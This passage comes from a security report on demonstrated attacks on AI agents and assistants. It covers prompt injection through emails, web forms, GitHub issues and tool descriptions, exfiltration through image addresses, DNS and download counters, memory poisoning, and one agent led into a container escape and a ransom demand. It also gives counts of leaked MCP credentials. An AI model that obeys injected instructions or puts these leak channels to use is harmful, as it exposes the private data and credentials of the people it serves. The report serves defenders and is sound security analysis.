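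Some agents can't have a narrow role, however. Straiker, another security vendor, attacked an agent whose job was to repair a company's systems. A single web request with hidden instructions caused the agent to start a new container as part of its supposed repair. The container escaped to the host machine, encrypted the application's files and replaced an online shop with a ransom demand. The attack then withstood the agent's recovery attempts for 20 minutes. Straiker attributes the weakness to the agent's design, not to Bedrock or the model. An agent that repairs infrastructure needs permission to change it, so the company would have to decide which repairs require someone else's approval.

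### Did any path reach a second provider?

In AgentCorruption, Zenity demonstrated a path to secrets that included API keys and OAuth tokens other agents used for business applications and outside services, according to Spcnet.it. Its account describes access to these credentials through a stolen role, but no login to another company's service with them. Whether they would have worked depends on the other providers' restrictions, such as limits on where a key may be used from.

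The security company XM Cyber similarly warns that an attacker who obtains the credentials Bedrock stores for connected services could move beyond AWS, according to VPNCentral's *Researchers outline eight AWS Bedrock attack paths that could expose enterprise data*. The warning is about what the credentials permit, and it follows from the way bearer tokens work.

Zenity Labs' *Inside the Agent Stack* describes a scenario in which an insider exploits the connection between providers. The insider registers a malicious MCP server, named to look like Salesforce's, with a gateway that a company's finance teams use to reach their applications. All the agents connected to the gateway discover the server automatically, without any change to their code. Hostile instructions in the server's tool description can make the agents send conversations and sensitive data to outside storage. The gateway also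 leads to the real Salesforce, so an agent under the insider's control may be able to use the company's legitimate access there. The attack depends on the gateway accepting the server because an employee registered it.

An attacker who has stolen the credentials for the support agent's role could probably use the agent's federated access to Google Cloud from another machine, without any stored key. This may be the shortest route from the agent to a second provider. Google Cloud's log would record the agent's usual identity.

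## Demonstrated attacks on assistants connected to business applications

Most of the attacks on AgentCore aimed to steal the credentials an agent uses. An assistant that works with its user's email and files can leak data even if no credentials are stolen, because it already has the access an attacker wants.

In these attacks, an outsider writes to a place the assistant reads, such as an inbox, a web form, a shared document or a calendar. When someone later gives the assistant an ordinary task, it reads the outsider's text, follows the instructions in it, searches private data, and sends out the result through a feature it is allowed to use. That feature is often the display of images. A browser fetches an image by sending a request to an address, which can contain extra text. If the model writes a confidential figure into the address, whoever runs the image server can read the figure in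 its logs. Willison (2025) had seen attacks of this kind in a dozen products, and attributes them to the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally.

Researchers call an attack on an assistant "zero-click" if the victim doesn't have to open a message, follow a link or approve anything, though the victim usually still has to use the assistant. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* (2026) describes an attack by Zenity on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. The user asked the agent to accept a calendar invitation, and content in the invitation made the agent read files on the user's computer and send them to the attacker. The user still got the expected answer. Perplexity fixed the problem before Zenity published the attack in March 2026.

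### EchoLeak, one boundary at a time

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions by searching the user's emails, documents and chats and passing the relevant ones to a model. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research group of the security firm Aim Security, told Microsoft that a single email could make Copilot leak whatever it had retrieved. Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May, and Aim Labs published its report on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

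*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces the attack through several defences. The email first got past a classifier that Microsoft calls XPIA, which looks for hostile instructions in the content Copilot reads.

Copilot put the stranger's email and the company's private documents into the same text with no boundary between them, so the email could influence what the model did with the documents. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) calls this an "LLM Scope Violation" and warns that other assistants that retrieve documents may have the same weakness.

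The attack then had to send the data to the attacker's server. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but the filter missed one way of writing them. An ordinary link would still have needed a click, so the attack used an image, which the browser loads automatically. The page also had a content security policy, a list of the servers from which it may load material. The attacker's server was not on the list, but an address belonging to Teams, Microsoft's chat service, was, and Teams could fetch an outside address on the browser's behalf. The attack therefore used Teams as a confused deputy, sending the image request through it to the attacker's server.

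Copilot stayed within the victim's permissions, but a finance director's permissions may cover most of what an attacker would want. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, Microsoft said that attackers had not accessed any user data.

### The same assistant a year later

Copilot remained vulnerable to this kind of attack after Microsoft's repairs. In June 2026, Microsoft patched SearchLeak, a flaw that the security firm Varonis had found and Microsoft had rated critical. According to SoylentNews' *SearchLeak exploit shows why the industry's approach to LLM security fails*, Copilot converted its output to plain text to stop the browser from loading images, but only after the answer was complete. The browser had already requested the image while the answer was still arriving. Varonis sent the request through Bing, Microsoft's search engine,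 which was on the list of permitted sites. This attack did require the victim to click a link.

The EchoLeak researchers, now at the network security company Cato Networks, published three more attack chains in December 2026. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes all three as zero-click attacks that begin with an email. Copilot refused a direct order in the email but followed the same order when the researchers presented it as a routine business requirement, according to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*.

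The chains differ in how the data gets out. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* gives the routes and repair dates:

- Copilot put the data in an image address, which Bing then fetched. Microsoft patched this on 15 November.
- Copilot created a document containing such an address, and a Microsoft service that processes files in the background visited it. Microsoft patched this on 11 November.
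- Code running in Copilot's sandbox sent the data out directly, although the sandbox was supposed to block outgoing traffic. Microsoft patched this on 17 September.

Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* notes that the second route could work even after the user had closed the chat. It dates Cato's reports to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August, so Microsoft fixed everything within four months of the first report. Cato knew of no affected customers, but concluded that Microsoft had made "too little progress" since EchoLeak. Cato has an interest in that conclusion because it sells protection for AI systems. Still, SearchLeak had used Bing to send data out only weeks before Cato began reporting its findings, which suggests that Microsoft had blocked one path through Bing but had not stopped attackers from using Bing as a relay.

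### Two attacks through one Salesforce form

Salesforce customers can put a form called Web-to-Lead on their public website. The form saves a visitor's answers directly to the company's customer records as a sales lead. An agent built on Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform, may later process that lead, so anyone on the internet can submit text for the agent to read.

Noma Security reported the first attack, ForcedLeak, to Salesforce on 28 July 2025. The researchers put instructions in the form's description field and waited for an employee to ask the agent about the lead (The Hacker News, 2025). The agent answered the question but also followed the instructions, searching for other leads and putting what it found in an image address. Salesforce's list of permitted sites should have blocked the image, but the list included a domain that Salesforce had let expire. An attacker could buy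 the domain for as little as $5 and receive the data there. Noma rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10.

The list included a domain that Salesforce had once trusted, but nobody had checked who currently owned it. Salesforce recovered the domain and, on 8 September 2025, began enforcing a list called Trusted URLs, which prevents its agents from sending output to any address not on that list.

Zenity's SalesBleed, published on 24 September 2026, used the same form and also made the agent query customer records, this time for company names and deal sizes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* says the attackers bypassed Trusted URLs with domain name lookups, the same kind of channel that leaked data from AWS's code interpreter. Zenity reported the problem in June, and Salesforce finished fixing it on 18 August.

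ForcedLeak relied on an outdated entry in the list, while SalesBleed relied on traffic that the list's enforcement did not cover. Both fixes blocked the route by which data left, but neither stopped the agent from reading a stranger's text and private records in the same task. Zenity points out that its instructions could have requested anything the agent's query tool could reach. In a typical deployment, that includes accounts and contacts.

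In April 2026, Capsule Security reported that text submitted through public forms could make agents leak data in both Salesforce's Agentforce and Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents. Both companies issued patches, according to OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database.

### AgentFlayer and ChatGPT's connectors

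ChatGPT can read accounts in other companies' services, such as Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub, through connectors that use OAuth grants. In August 2025, Zenity presented a group of attacks called AgentFlayer, one of which used a shared document containing hidden instructions. When the user asked ChatGPT to work with the document, the instructions made it search the user's Google Drive for API keys and put them in an image address.

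AgentFlayer also targeted a customer-service agent built with Copilot Studio. An email from a stranger led the agent to send back customer records. *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) presents the result as a full theft of the data available to the agent. OpenAI and Microsoft both issued fixes.

Researchers at the security firm Radware attacked ChatGPT's connectors twice more. Their first attack, ShadowLeak, used an email to make ChatGPT's research agent add private Gmail data to a web address and open it. OpenAI responded by allowing ChatGPT to open addresses only exactly as it had received them. The second attack, ZombieAgent, got around this rule. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, the attacker supplied a set of complete addresses in advance, each standing for one character, and ChatGPT spelled out the private data by opening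 them in the right order.

The method works because a choice carries information even when every option is permitted. If an agent can choose freely among N addresses that the attacker can watch, each request can convey up to

log₂ N bits

OpenAI's rule prevented the model from writing an address, but the model could still choose one based on private data it had read. Choosing between two addresses conveys one bit per request, which is enough to send any message slowly, and choosing among 32 conveys five bits. Radware reported ZombieAgent in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in mid-December.

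### Poisoned tools

All these attackers wrote in places where companies expect to find strangers' text. Tool poisoning puts the instructions in a tool's description instead.

Zenity Labs' *Inside the Agent Stack* describes an attack in which an insider registers a fake Salesforce server with a company's gateway. The attack succeeds only if the gateway trusts the server because an employee registered it, and the model treats the server's description as guidance from its owner. The harness must then let sensitive data go to outside storage without checking whether the task requires it.

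An incoming email filter would not catch this attack because it involves no email. Salesforce's Trusted URLs list would not help either, because it governs only Salesforce's own agents, and this agent is not one of them. If the agent also used the company's legitimate access to Salesforce, its activity there would look like an ordinary request from an authorised application. The scenario describes a possible path and does not indicate how many companies would let an employee register such a server.

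### Injections that outlast the session

Closing the chat ends most injections because the model no longer reads the hostile text. Memory poisoning avoids this by making the assistant save the hostile instructions as a note. In later sessions, the harness gives the model that note along with the user's real preferences, and the model cannot reliably tell which notes the user wanted.

The ZombieAgent attack could place instructions in ChatGPT's memory, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). Varonis demonstrated the same idea on Copilot with CoSnitch, an attack that only required the user to ask for a summary of the attacker's web page. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that the planted instructions survived password changes, the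 ending of all sessions and the re-registration of the user's device. Those steps work against a stolen login, but CoSnitch didn't use one, so removing the attacker would require finding and deleting the planted instructions. Varonis reported the flaw to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft, which rated its severity 8.8 out of 10, has since patched it.

An attacker can also plant an agent that keeps running in the victim's account. In 2026, Zenity showed that one click on a link could create a ChatGPT agent that used the applications the victim had already connected. The agent checked the victim's inbox every five minutes for new instructions from the attacker. No consent screen appeared, because the OAuth grants already existed, and the link's instructions set every permission to "Never ask" (The Decoder, *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*).

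Ordinary business records can store hostile text too. A sales lead with hidden instructions can sit in the database for months before an agent reads it. So after ForcedLeak, Salesforce customers were advised to search their existing leads for suspicious entries as well as turn on the new protection.

### Soft and hard limits

The repeated repairs have led to a dispute about which kinds of protection are worth having. Soft limits, such as Microsoft's XPIA classifier or training a model to ignore hostile text, depend on a model's judgement. Ordinary software enforces hard limits, such as a list of permitted addresses or the removal of a feature, regardless of what the model produces.

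Critics of soft limits argue that an attacker can always try another wording. ReLeak supports them, since the same request failed when phrased as an order but worked when phrased as a business requirement. Nasr and colleagues found the same weakness in the classifiers they tested. SoylentNews's article criticises the industry's guardrails in general as improvised attempts to contain the consequences of an unsolved problem.

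The attacks also provide an argument for soft limits, because hard limits failed in nearly all of them. EchoLeak got past both link removal and the list of permitted sites, ForcedLeak used an expired domain to get past the list, and ZombieAgent worked without breaking OpenAI's rule. In March 2026, Oasis Security published an attack on Anthropic's Claude called Claudy Day, which sent data out through Anthropic's own file interface. A rule that lets an assistant contact only its own vendor can't stop such a transfer unless it also checks whose account receives the file.

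These attacks are weaker evidence against hard limits than they appear. Researchers publish the attacks that work, so the record includes limits that failed but few of the attempts that limits stopped. Each hard limit also failed because of a specific gap, such as a domain that nobody had renewed, and once the company closed that gap, rewording the attack could not reopen it. By contrast, when a classifier misses an email, its developer can add the email to the training data but can't show that the next version will catch a paraphrase.

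Hard limits reduce usefulness more, however. OpenAI's rule on addresses stopped ChatGPT from filling in a search address for users who wanted one. Salesforce administrators had to list every outside domain their agents needed or risk disruption, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. An administrator in a hurry may avoid this work by permitting a whole hosting service. PromptArmor warns against this where strangers can publish on the permitted site, because an attacker could publish there too.

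Salesforce also made its agents ask for confirmation before actions such as cancelling an order or resetting a password. Its *Security Advisories* acknowledge that users would see such questions more often. Confirmation is partly a hard rule, because the software always asks, but the protection then depends on whether a tired employee reads the question. It also does nothing about a leak through an image unless the software counts loading an image as an action that needs confirmation.

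Another option, which PromptArmor recommends, is a Salesforce setting that replaces sensitive values with placeholders before the text reaches the model. The model then can't write a bank account number into an address, but it also can't detect a missing digit in that number. For the support agent, the protection would be worth this limitation in most tickets, since the agent can explain a failed export without the customer's payment details.

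### When entry, data and exit belong to different companies

The table shows where each part of the main attacks was located.

| Attack | Entry | Private data | Exit | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email to a Microsoft 365 user | Microsoft 365 | An image request through Teams | May 2025 |
| ForcedLeak | Salesforce web form | Salesforce | An image on an expired domain | Trusted URLs enforced from 8 September 2025 |
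| ZombieAgent | Email in Gmail | Gmail and other connected services | Addresses that ChatGPT opened | Mid-December 2025 |
| SalesBleed | Salesforce web form | Salesforce | Domain name lookups | 18 August 2026 |
| ReLeak | Email to a Microsoft 365 user | Microsoft 365 | Bing, a document service or the code sandbox | 17 September to 15 November 2026 |

In four of the five attacks, one company ran the service that received the hostile text, the data store and the assistant that connected them. Microsoft and Salesforce still missed the attacks, so using a single supplier does not guarantee safety. But each company could close the attack path alone because it controlled every part that needed changing.

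ZombieAgent is closer to the case of an agent that works across several providers. Suppose the hostile email arrives in Gmail and asks for code from a private GitHub repository. Google delivers the email and lets ChatGPT read it under a valid grant, and GitHub lets ChatGPT read the repository under another. OpenAI's software then opens some web addresses, and Google and GitHub can't see those requests. OpenAI handles every step, but each action is permitted, so it has to recognise from the series of actions that the user didn't want them.

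The victim's own company may see even less. In ShadowLeak, the data left directly from OpenAI's cloud and never crossed the company's network, so monitoring equipment there could not detect the theft. The company could check Google's and GitHub's access logs, but those would show an employee-authorised application reading data it was allowed to read. A provider can cut off such an application, as Salesforce did with Salesloft's Drift in August 2025, but it first needs a reason to suspect the application.

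## Demonstrated attacks on coding agents and build pipelines

Attackers can do more with a private code repository than steal its contents, because changes to it can end up running in the company's clouds. Most software teams test and release code through a build pipeline. On GitHub, a file called a workflow lists the pipeline's steps and the events that start them, such as a new issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). The steps run on a temporary machine called a runner.

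A workflow needs credentials to release software. It may hold a static cloud key, or GitHub may issue it a signed identity token that a cloud provider exchanges for temporary credentials. Anyone with a GitHub account can usually open an issue or a pull request on a public repository, so the same runner can process text from strangers and have access to deployment credentials.

Workflows were easier to secure when they followed fixed steps. GitHub designed its workflows for deterministic automation, but a coding agent can treat ordinary language as an instruction (Microsoft, 2026). Daelman reports in *PromptPwnd* that the security company Aikido found this weakness in the pipelines of at least five Fortune 500 companies. It also affected Google's repository for its coding agent, Gemini CLI, and Google fixed the problem within four days.

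### What an agent gains by starting a workflow

As Goel warned, an agent outside the pipeline can also use the pipeline's credentials. For example, if the company lets its support agent propose code fixes, the agent's own credentials would cover only the repository, but a workflow that runs on each change may hold an AWS role for deploying software. What the agent controls determines how much of that role's access it gains.

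| What the agent can do | What it gains |
|---|---|
| Start a workflow with fixed steps | The workflow's usual effects, at a time the agent chooses |
| Choose the workflow's inputs | Also whatever the inputs can change, such as which system receives the release |
| Change the code that the workflow tests or builds | The ability to run its own code with the credentials available to that step |
| Change the workflow itself | Any credentials that GitHub and the cloud allow the workflow to request |

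If the agent can influence workflows w₁ to wₙ, the upper limit of its authority is

P(agent) ∪ P(w₁) ∪ … ∪ P(wₙ)

An agent whose only listed permission is access to one repository might therefore reach AWS, Google Cloud and a package registry. The clouds' logs would record the workflow's identity, not the agent's.

Allowing the pipeline's agent to read only issues filed from the company's own accounts gives only partial protection. The support agent files bug reports from a company account, so if it copies a hostile sentence from a ticket into a report, the rule still allows the pipeline's agent to read it.

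### One token for every repository

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) described an attack on an agent connected to GitHub through GitHub's official MCP server. The researchers set up an account with one public repository and several private ones, then placed a hostile issue in the public repository.

The attack began when the user asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the repository's open issues. The agent read the hostile issue, fetched information from the private repositories and put it into a pull request on the public one. Anyone could read the pull request, which included the names of the user's private projects, a plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

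*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) traces the leak to a single token that covered every repository the user could reach. GitHub worked as intended when it let a stranger open an issue, as did the MCP server when it carried out the agent's calls. The user could still have stopped the leak, because Claude Desktop asks for approval before each tool call by default. Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, but gives no figure.

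The server contained no bug, so GitHub could not fix the weakness by changing the server alone. Invariant Labs proposes a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session, and offers software to enforce it. The rule would have stopped this attack without requiring a new token for every task, but it would also stop an engineer from using the agent to compare two repositories in one session. It would not protect the support agent's customer records, because copying a record from AWS into a public issue involves only one repository.

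A similar leak later appeared in GitHub's own automated workflows. In July 2026, Noma Security showed that an outsider could extract private repository data by opening one public issue (Vaughan, 2026, *GitLost and the Agentic Workflow Injection Threat*). In the earlier case, the attacker had to wait for a user to ask about the issues.

### Comment and Control

Security engineer Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, attacked three vendors' agents through text on GitHub. The agents had secrets in their environment, and the attacks made them publish those secrets on GitHub. Guan called the method Comment and Control. The table uses details from SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

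| Agent | Where the hostile text was | Vendor's response | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | The title of a pull request | Rated the issue critical and blocked one tool | $100 |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | An issue's title and comments | Added warnings to the model's instructions | $1,337 |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | A hidden comment in an issue | Called it a known architectural limitation | $500 |

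The Anthropic agent presented the stolen credentials as a security finding or left them in the workflow's log. The agent needed both channels for its job, so a network rule that blocked every site except GitHub would not have stopped the leak.

Guan argues that the fixes left the main problem in place. Google added warnings, which are a soft limit, and left the agent's tools unchanged. Anthropic removed one tool instead of allowing only the tools that a security review requires. Guan expects the attack on Anthropic's agent to work again with different wording, but he did not attempt a full bypass after the fix.

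### Three repairs at Anthropic

In 2026, Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee Security, attacked coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the vendors' own repositories. In *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, Arent describes Meged's talk at the Black Hat security conference, including the order in which Anthropic made its repairs.

An outsider could start the agent in Anthropic's default workflow by opening an issue and mentioning Claude. Nobody was there to approve the agent's actions, so the harness pre-approved some commands and ran 23 checks for suspicious ones. Meged found that an ordinary option of one approved command could start another program. The checks, which searched for suspicious text, did not flag it, and the attack obtained all of the workflow's secrets. Anthropic then removed most commands from the workflow's permissions.

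The Claude Code harness still automatically approved a list of more than 40 read-only commands. It restricted only those on a second, shorter list to the project's folder. Meged used a command that was on the first list but not the second to read files elsewhere on the runner. Anthropic replied that it had never intended this restriction as a security barrier but would be interested in a way to get data out. He then found a reporting option that published every tool result in the run's summary, and Anthropic closed that route.

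The agent could still read the secrets, so Meged looked for another way to send them out. Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages could access about 98 sites without asking for permission, including Hugging Face, where anyone can publish AI models. Each request for certain model files raised a public download counter. As in the ZombieAgent attack, an attacker could make the agent spell out a secret through a series of choices. Here the agent would choose among 64 models, and the attacker would read the secret from their download counters.

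Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.163 of Claude Code. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the official vulnerability record from 23 June, lists no known exploitation. The three fixes took about three months. According to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*, Anthropic issued several patches before assigning the vulnerability number, CVE-2026-54316. A security team that tracked only CVE numbers could have missed the earlier patches.

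Meged told Help Net Security (*An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*) that each of Anthropic's fixes closed the hole he had reported, and that they were not lazy or inadequate. But he also learned from each one where to look next. He criticises paying for one bypass at a time, because a vendor can then treat every finding as closed while the underlying exposure remains.

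### Google's 10.0 and OpenAI's shared folder

Google published advisory GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g on 24 April 2026 and credited Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reproduces the text, which covers two flaws in Gemini CLI. The first was that Gemini CLI, when run with no person present, automatically trusted the folder it was working in and loaded settings from it, so a stranger's pull request could supply settings that made the runner execute code. The second affected a mode in which Gemini CLI approves every tool call. In this mode, it ignored the operator's detailed list of permitted commands, so it allowed others even if the operator had permitted only a few harmless ones.

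Google had also tried to hide the secrets from the agent. The harness removed them from the environment it gave to the agent's commands, but kept the originals in another process on the same machine, where those commands could read them. In Goel's experiment, removing secrets from the environment stopped the leaks, but that safeguard works only if the agent can't read them anywhere else.

The advisory's severity score is 10.0, the maximum. An outsider could exploit the flaws over the network, without an account on the system or any help from a user, to read, change or destroy data. The score measures how bad an attack could be, not how likely one is. It is also a poor basis for ranking the vendors, because their scores can come from different versions of the scale. MITRE gives Anthropic's last flaw 6.0, but INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) scores it 9.1 on the older version, which Google's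 10.0 also uses.

Google now requires operators to declare a folder trusted before Gemini CLI loads the folder's settings, and it enforces the list of permitted commands. The change affects unattended workflows, and Google warned that some would not work properly until their owners adjusted them. Google's GitHub action normally downloads the latest version of Gemini CLI, so many users received the patch automatically. Companies that had pinned the tool to a specific version, a common precaution against tampered updates, had to upgrade manually.

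OpenAI's case involved two agents in a workflow that looked for duplicate issues. The first agent read an issue submitted by a stranger and was supposed to have no tools. Ordinary software checked its answer, and a second agent, which held a GitHub token, acted on the result. But the agents shared a folder, so the first could write a file there that the second would load as its own instructions. The check did not detect the file because it examined only the first agent's answer.

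This is close to the reader-and-worker design that might protect the support agent. Restricting the reader's answers to a fixed list does not help if the two agents also share storage. OpenAI separated the jobs, gave each its own copy of the repository and made the sandbox read-only.

### How safe decisions combine into a leak

Meged argues that the weaknesses lay in how the harnesses combined their trust decisions, and that prompt injection only delivered the attack. In the second Anthropic case, the harness approved a command because the command only read a file, then published the output because it was configured to. Meged told Help Net Security that "neither decision is wrong alone."

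A read-only command changes nothing, but its output is safe to publish only if it contains no secrets. Checking that the command is read-only doesn't test for secrets, so the harness can apply both rules as designed and still leak a key. Meged recommends checking a result again when another component uses it, because that component may have more authority or a wider audience.

The claim fits OpenAI's workflow well, since the check on the first agent's answer worked and the damage came through the folder. It fits Google's less well, because ignoring an operator's list of permitted commands is an error whatever happens to the output. Anthropic's shorter list was also incomplete, although Anthropic disputed that the list was a security barrier. The attacks therefore combined a design problem with ordinary software mistakes, and fixing a mistake could block a particular attack path without controlling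 where else the output might go.

### Why a list of approved domains fails

The Hugging Face attack used a site that Anthropic had approved. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, exploited the same kind of trust more directly in a test for a client. Mandiant reported the case in September 2026, and Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes it.

The client had an internal assistant that managed code repositories and build pipelines. The testers persuaded the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test, and gave it an access token for a GitHub repository they controlled. The assistant copied sensitive internal repositories there. The client's rules allowed the transfer because GitHub was an approved domain.

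The testers supplied their own credential for the outside account, so they did not have to steal one. The assistant needed its legitimate access only to read the internal repositories.

A domain allowlist restricts which sites an agent can contact, but not which accounts on those sites. Approving GitHub, for example, gives the agent access to an attacker's repositories as well as the company's. The list is a reliable barrier only if no listed site lets an attacker receive the agent's data or observe an effect of its requests. A server that only the company uses may meet this condition, but public code hosts, shared document services and Hugging Face, where an attacker can watch download counters, do not.

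OSV's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026) describes a simpler allow-list failure, an earlier Claude Code flaw in which the software did not properly validate trusted addresses, so an attacker's domain could pass. Comparing domain names correctly fixes this flaw, but it would not have stopped Mandiant's testers, whose destination really was GitHub.

A narrower rule could allow access only to a specific GitHub organisation or repository. An ordinary firewall may be unable to enforce it, because encryption hides the part of the URL after the domain name, so the rule belongs in the harness or in a proxy that can inspect the request. The harness could also attach the company's credential itself and reject any token supplied in a conversation. Either measure would have blocked Mandiant's transfer, provided the company's credential could not write to the outside account, but neither would have stopped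 the GitHub MCP leak, in which the agent published private data in the user's own public repository.

### Default settings and the missing step into the cloud

Several of the attacks in this group depended on how the workflow was configured. Help Net Security's article on Novee is therefore too broad in saying that any organisation running one of the three agents "out of the box" has the same exposure.

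| Finding | Was a default or recommended setting enough? |
|---|---|
| GitHub MCP | No. The user had to relax the default approvals or accept the harmful calls |
| Comment and Control, Anthropic | Not for an outsider under GitHub's ordinary trigger; the workflow had to provide secrets |
| Comment and Control, Google | Yes, once a workflow ran the agent on outsiders' issues |
| Comment and Control, Copilot | No. Somebody had to assign the hostile issue to Copilot |
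| Novee, Anthropic | Yes. Meged used the default workflow |
| Novee, Google | Yes. Meged used the configuration Google recommended for untrusted input |
| Novee, OpenAI | No. The attack needed two stages that shared a folder, although OpenAI itself used this design |
| Mandiant | No vendor default was involved. The client had approved GitHub, and the testers could talk to its assistant |

The second row reflects a protection noted in OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*. GitHub normally withholds secrets when a pull request comes from a fork, a separate copy of a repository that strangers usually use to propose changes. Workflows triggered by a new issue don't have this protection, and most of the other pipeline attacks entered through them.

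ThreatCluster's *Vulnerabilities in AI Coding Tools Expose GitHub Secrets to Attackers* (2026) reports that Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories, so even unusual settings can be common enough to matter. The count excludes private repositories and doesn't show how many of the public ones were exploitable.

These attacks obtained GitHub tokens, model providers' API keys and private code, but none of the accounts describes a researcher using a secret stolen from a pipeline to enter a cloud account. A flaw that GMO Flatt Security disclosed on 1 June 2026 came closer to allowing this. *Lessons from the Claude Code GitHub Action RCE* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that an outsider could use Anthropic's GitHub action to steal workflow identity tokens, which clouds can exchange for temporary credentials. The flaw, which scored 7.8, also let the attacker push malicious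 code to the repository.

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes how testers sent hostile code to a customer's chatbot. The chatbot handled the code safely in its reply, but when the testers asked it to summarise the application's log, a background browser loaded the original code and gave them access to other cloud resources. This test did not involve a build pipeline. In a real attack, SiliconANGLE reports, a criminal used an exposed GitHub token to set up computing resources, and the Nx and Shai-Hulud attacks spread through stolen developer credentials.

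A stolen identity token gives access to a cloud account only if the account's trust rules accept it. A company can configure AWS to accept tokens only from a particular repository and branch, which excludes tokens that an attacker obtains from another project. But if the attacker has taken over an agent inside the approved workflow, that agent's token meets those conditions.

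## Counts of exposed servers, leaked keys and attack attempts

To find out how many companies are exposed to such attacks, security firms have read public code, scanned the internet and run decoy servers that record what attackers try. Many of these firms sell protection against the problems they count, and their methods mostly miss agents that companies run privately.

### Credentials that MCP servers ask for

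*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) describes a study by Astrix, which sells security for non-human identities. Astrix collected 5,205 GitHub repositories that appeared to contain MCP servers, downloaded their READMEs (the pages that introduce each project) and used a language model to classify them. About 88% of the servers needed credentials. About 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth.

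About 30% of the repositories did not contain real servers, so the percentages probably describe some 3,600 servers, not 5,205. The model put 26.4% of servers in an "unknown" group because their READMEs mentioned credentials without making the type clear. Depending on what those servers use, the share using static credentials could be anywhere from 53% to about 79%, and the share using OAuth from 8.5% to about 35%. Static credentials are therefore more common than OAuth, provided the model classified the other servers correctly.

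The sample also favoured repositories with many stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and popular projects may handle credentials better than obscure ones. Skverer estimates that GitHub holds about 20,000 MCP servers and argues that covering 19% of them keeps the error small, but a large sample doesn't remove that bias.

More importantly, the study counts published programs, so a server that nobody runs counts the same as one that thousands of companies use. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, which has the same limitation, estimates that between 600 and 1,650 of more than 19,000 MCP repositories contain exploitable vulnerabilities. The number of repositories had grown so fast that Trend Micro's researchers wondered whether MCP servers outnumbered their users.

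### Leaked keys that still work

GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting leaked secrets, scans the code that people publish on GitHub. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files in 2025. It partly blames the setup guides of popular servers, which show users how to put a key directly into the file. When GitGuardian tested the secrets, 2,117 worked, a share of

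2,117 / 24,008 ≈ 8.8%

The remaining 91% are not all harmless, because some may have worked until shortly before the test and others belong to services that GitGuardian cannot check automatically. Of 1.3 million secrets that it cannot test, GitGuardian rates about 17,000 as critical. However, it estimates that about 10% of working secrets have little impact, for example because they open only a test account.

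GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026), a shorter web version of the full report, lists the most common working secrets in MCP files. Google API keys rank first at 19.2%, followed by PostgreSQL database logins at 14%, which cover roughly 300 databases. Keys for three services that search or read the web make up another 34%. A stolen search key mostly lets a thief run searches at the owner's expense, while a stolen database login may expose customer records.

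The count covers only public code. In 2025, 5.6% of the public repositories that GitGuardian monitored contained at least one secret, compared with 32.2% of internal ones. More than 64% of the secrets that GitGuardian had confirmed as working in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

In 2025, 3.2% of code changes written with the coding agent Claude Code leaked a secret, about twice the rate for all public changes. For much of the year, the Claude Code changes were also about twice as long, which may explain a good part of the difference. By December, their leak rate had fallen to that of human-written changes.

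The Shai-Hulud 2 worm collected secrets from 6,943 computers of the kind on which AI agents work. GitGuardian found 33,185 unique secrets in the stolen data, of which at least 3,760 still worked. On average, each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so deleting a key from one settings file would often leave copies that an agent's script could read. The sample doesn't represent developers' computers in general, because it includes only machines that installed an infected package, and 59% of them were pipeline runners.

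### Servers that anyone can reach

Help Net Security's *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026) reports that Censys, a company that scans the public internet, searched for 44 AI-related products and found them at 164,088 addresses in October 2025 and 267,915 in July 2026, an increase of 63%. The number of exposed control panels for OpenClaw, an agent that people host themselves, rose from two in January to 85,478 in early April.

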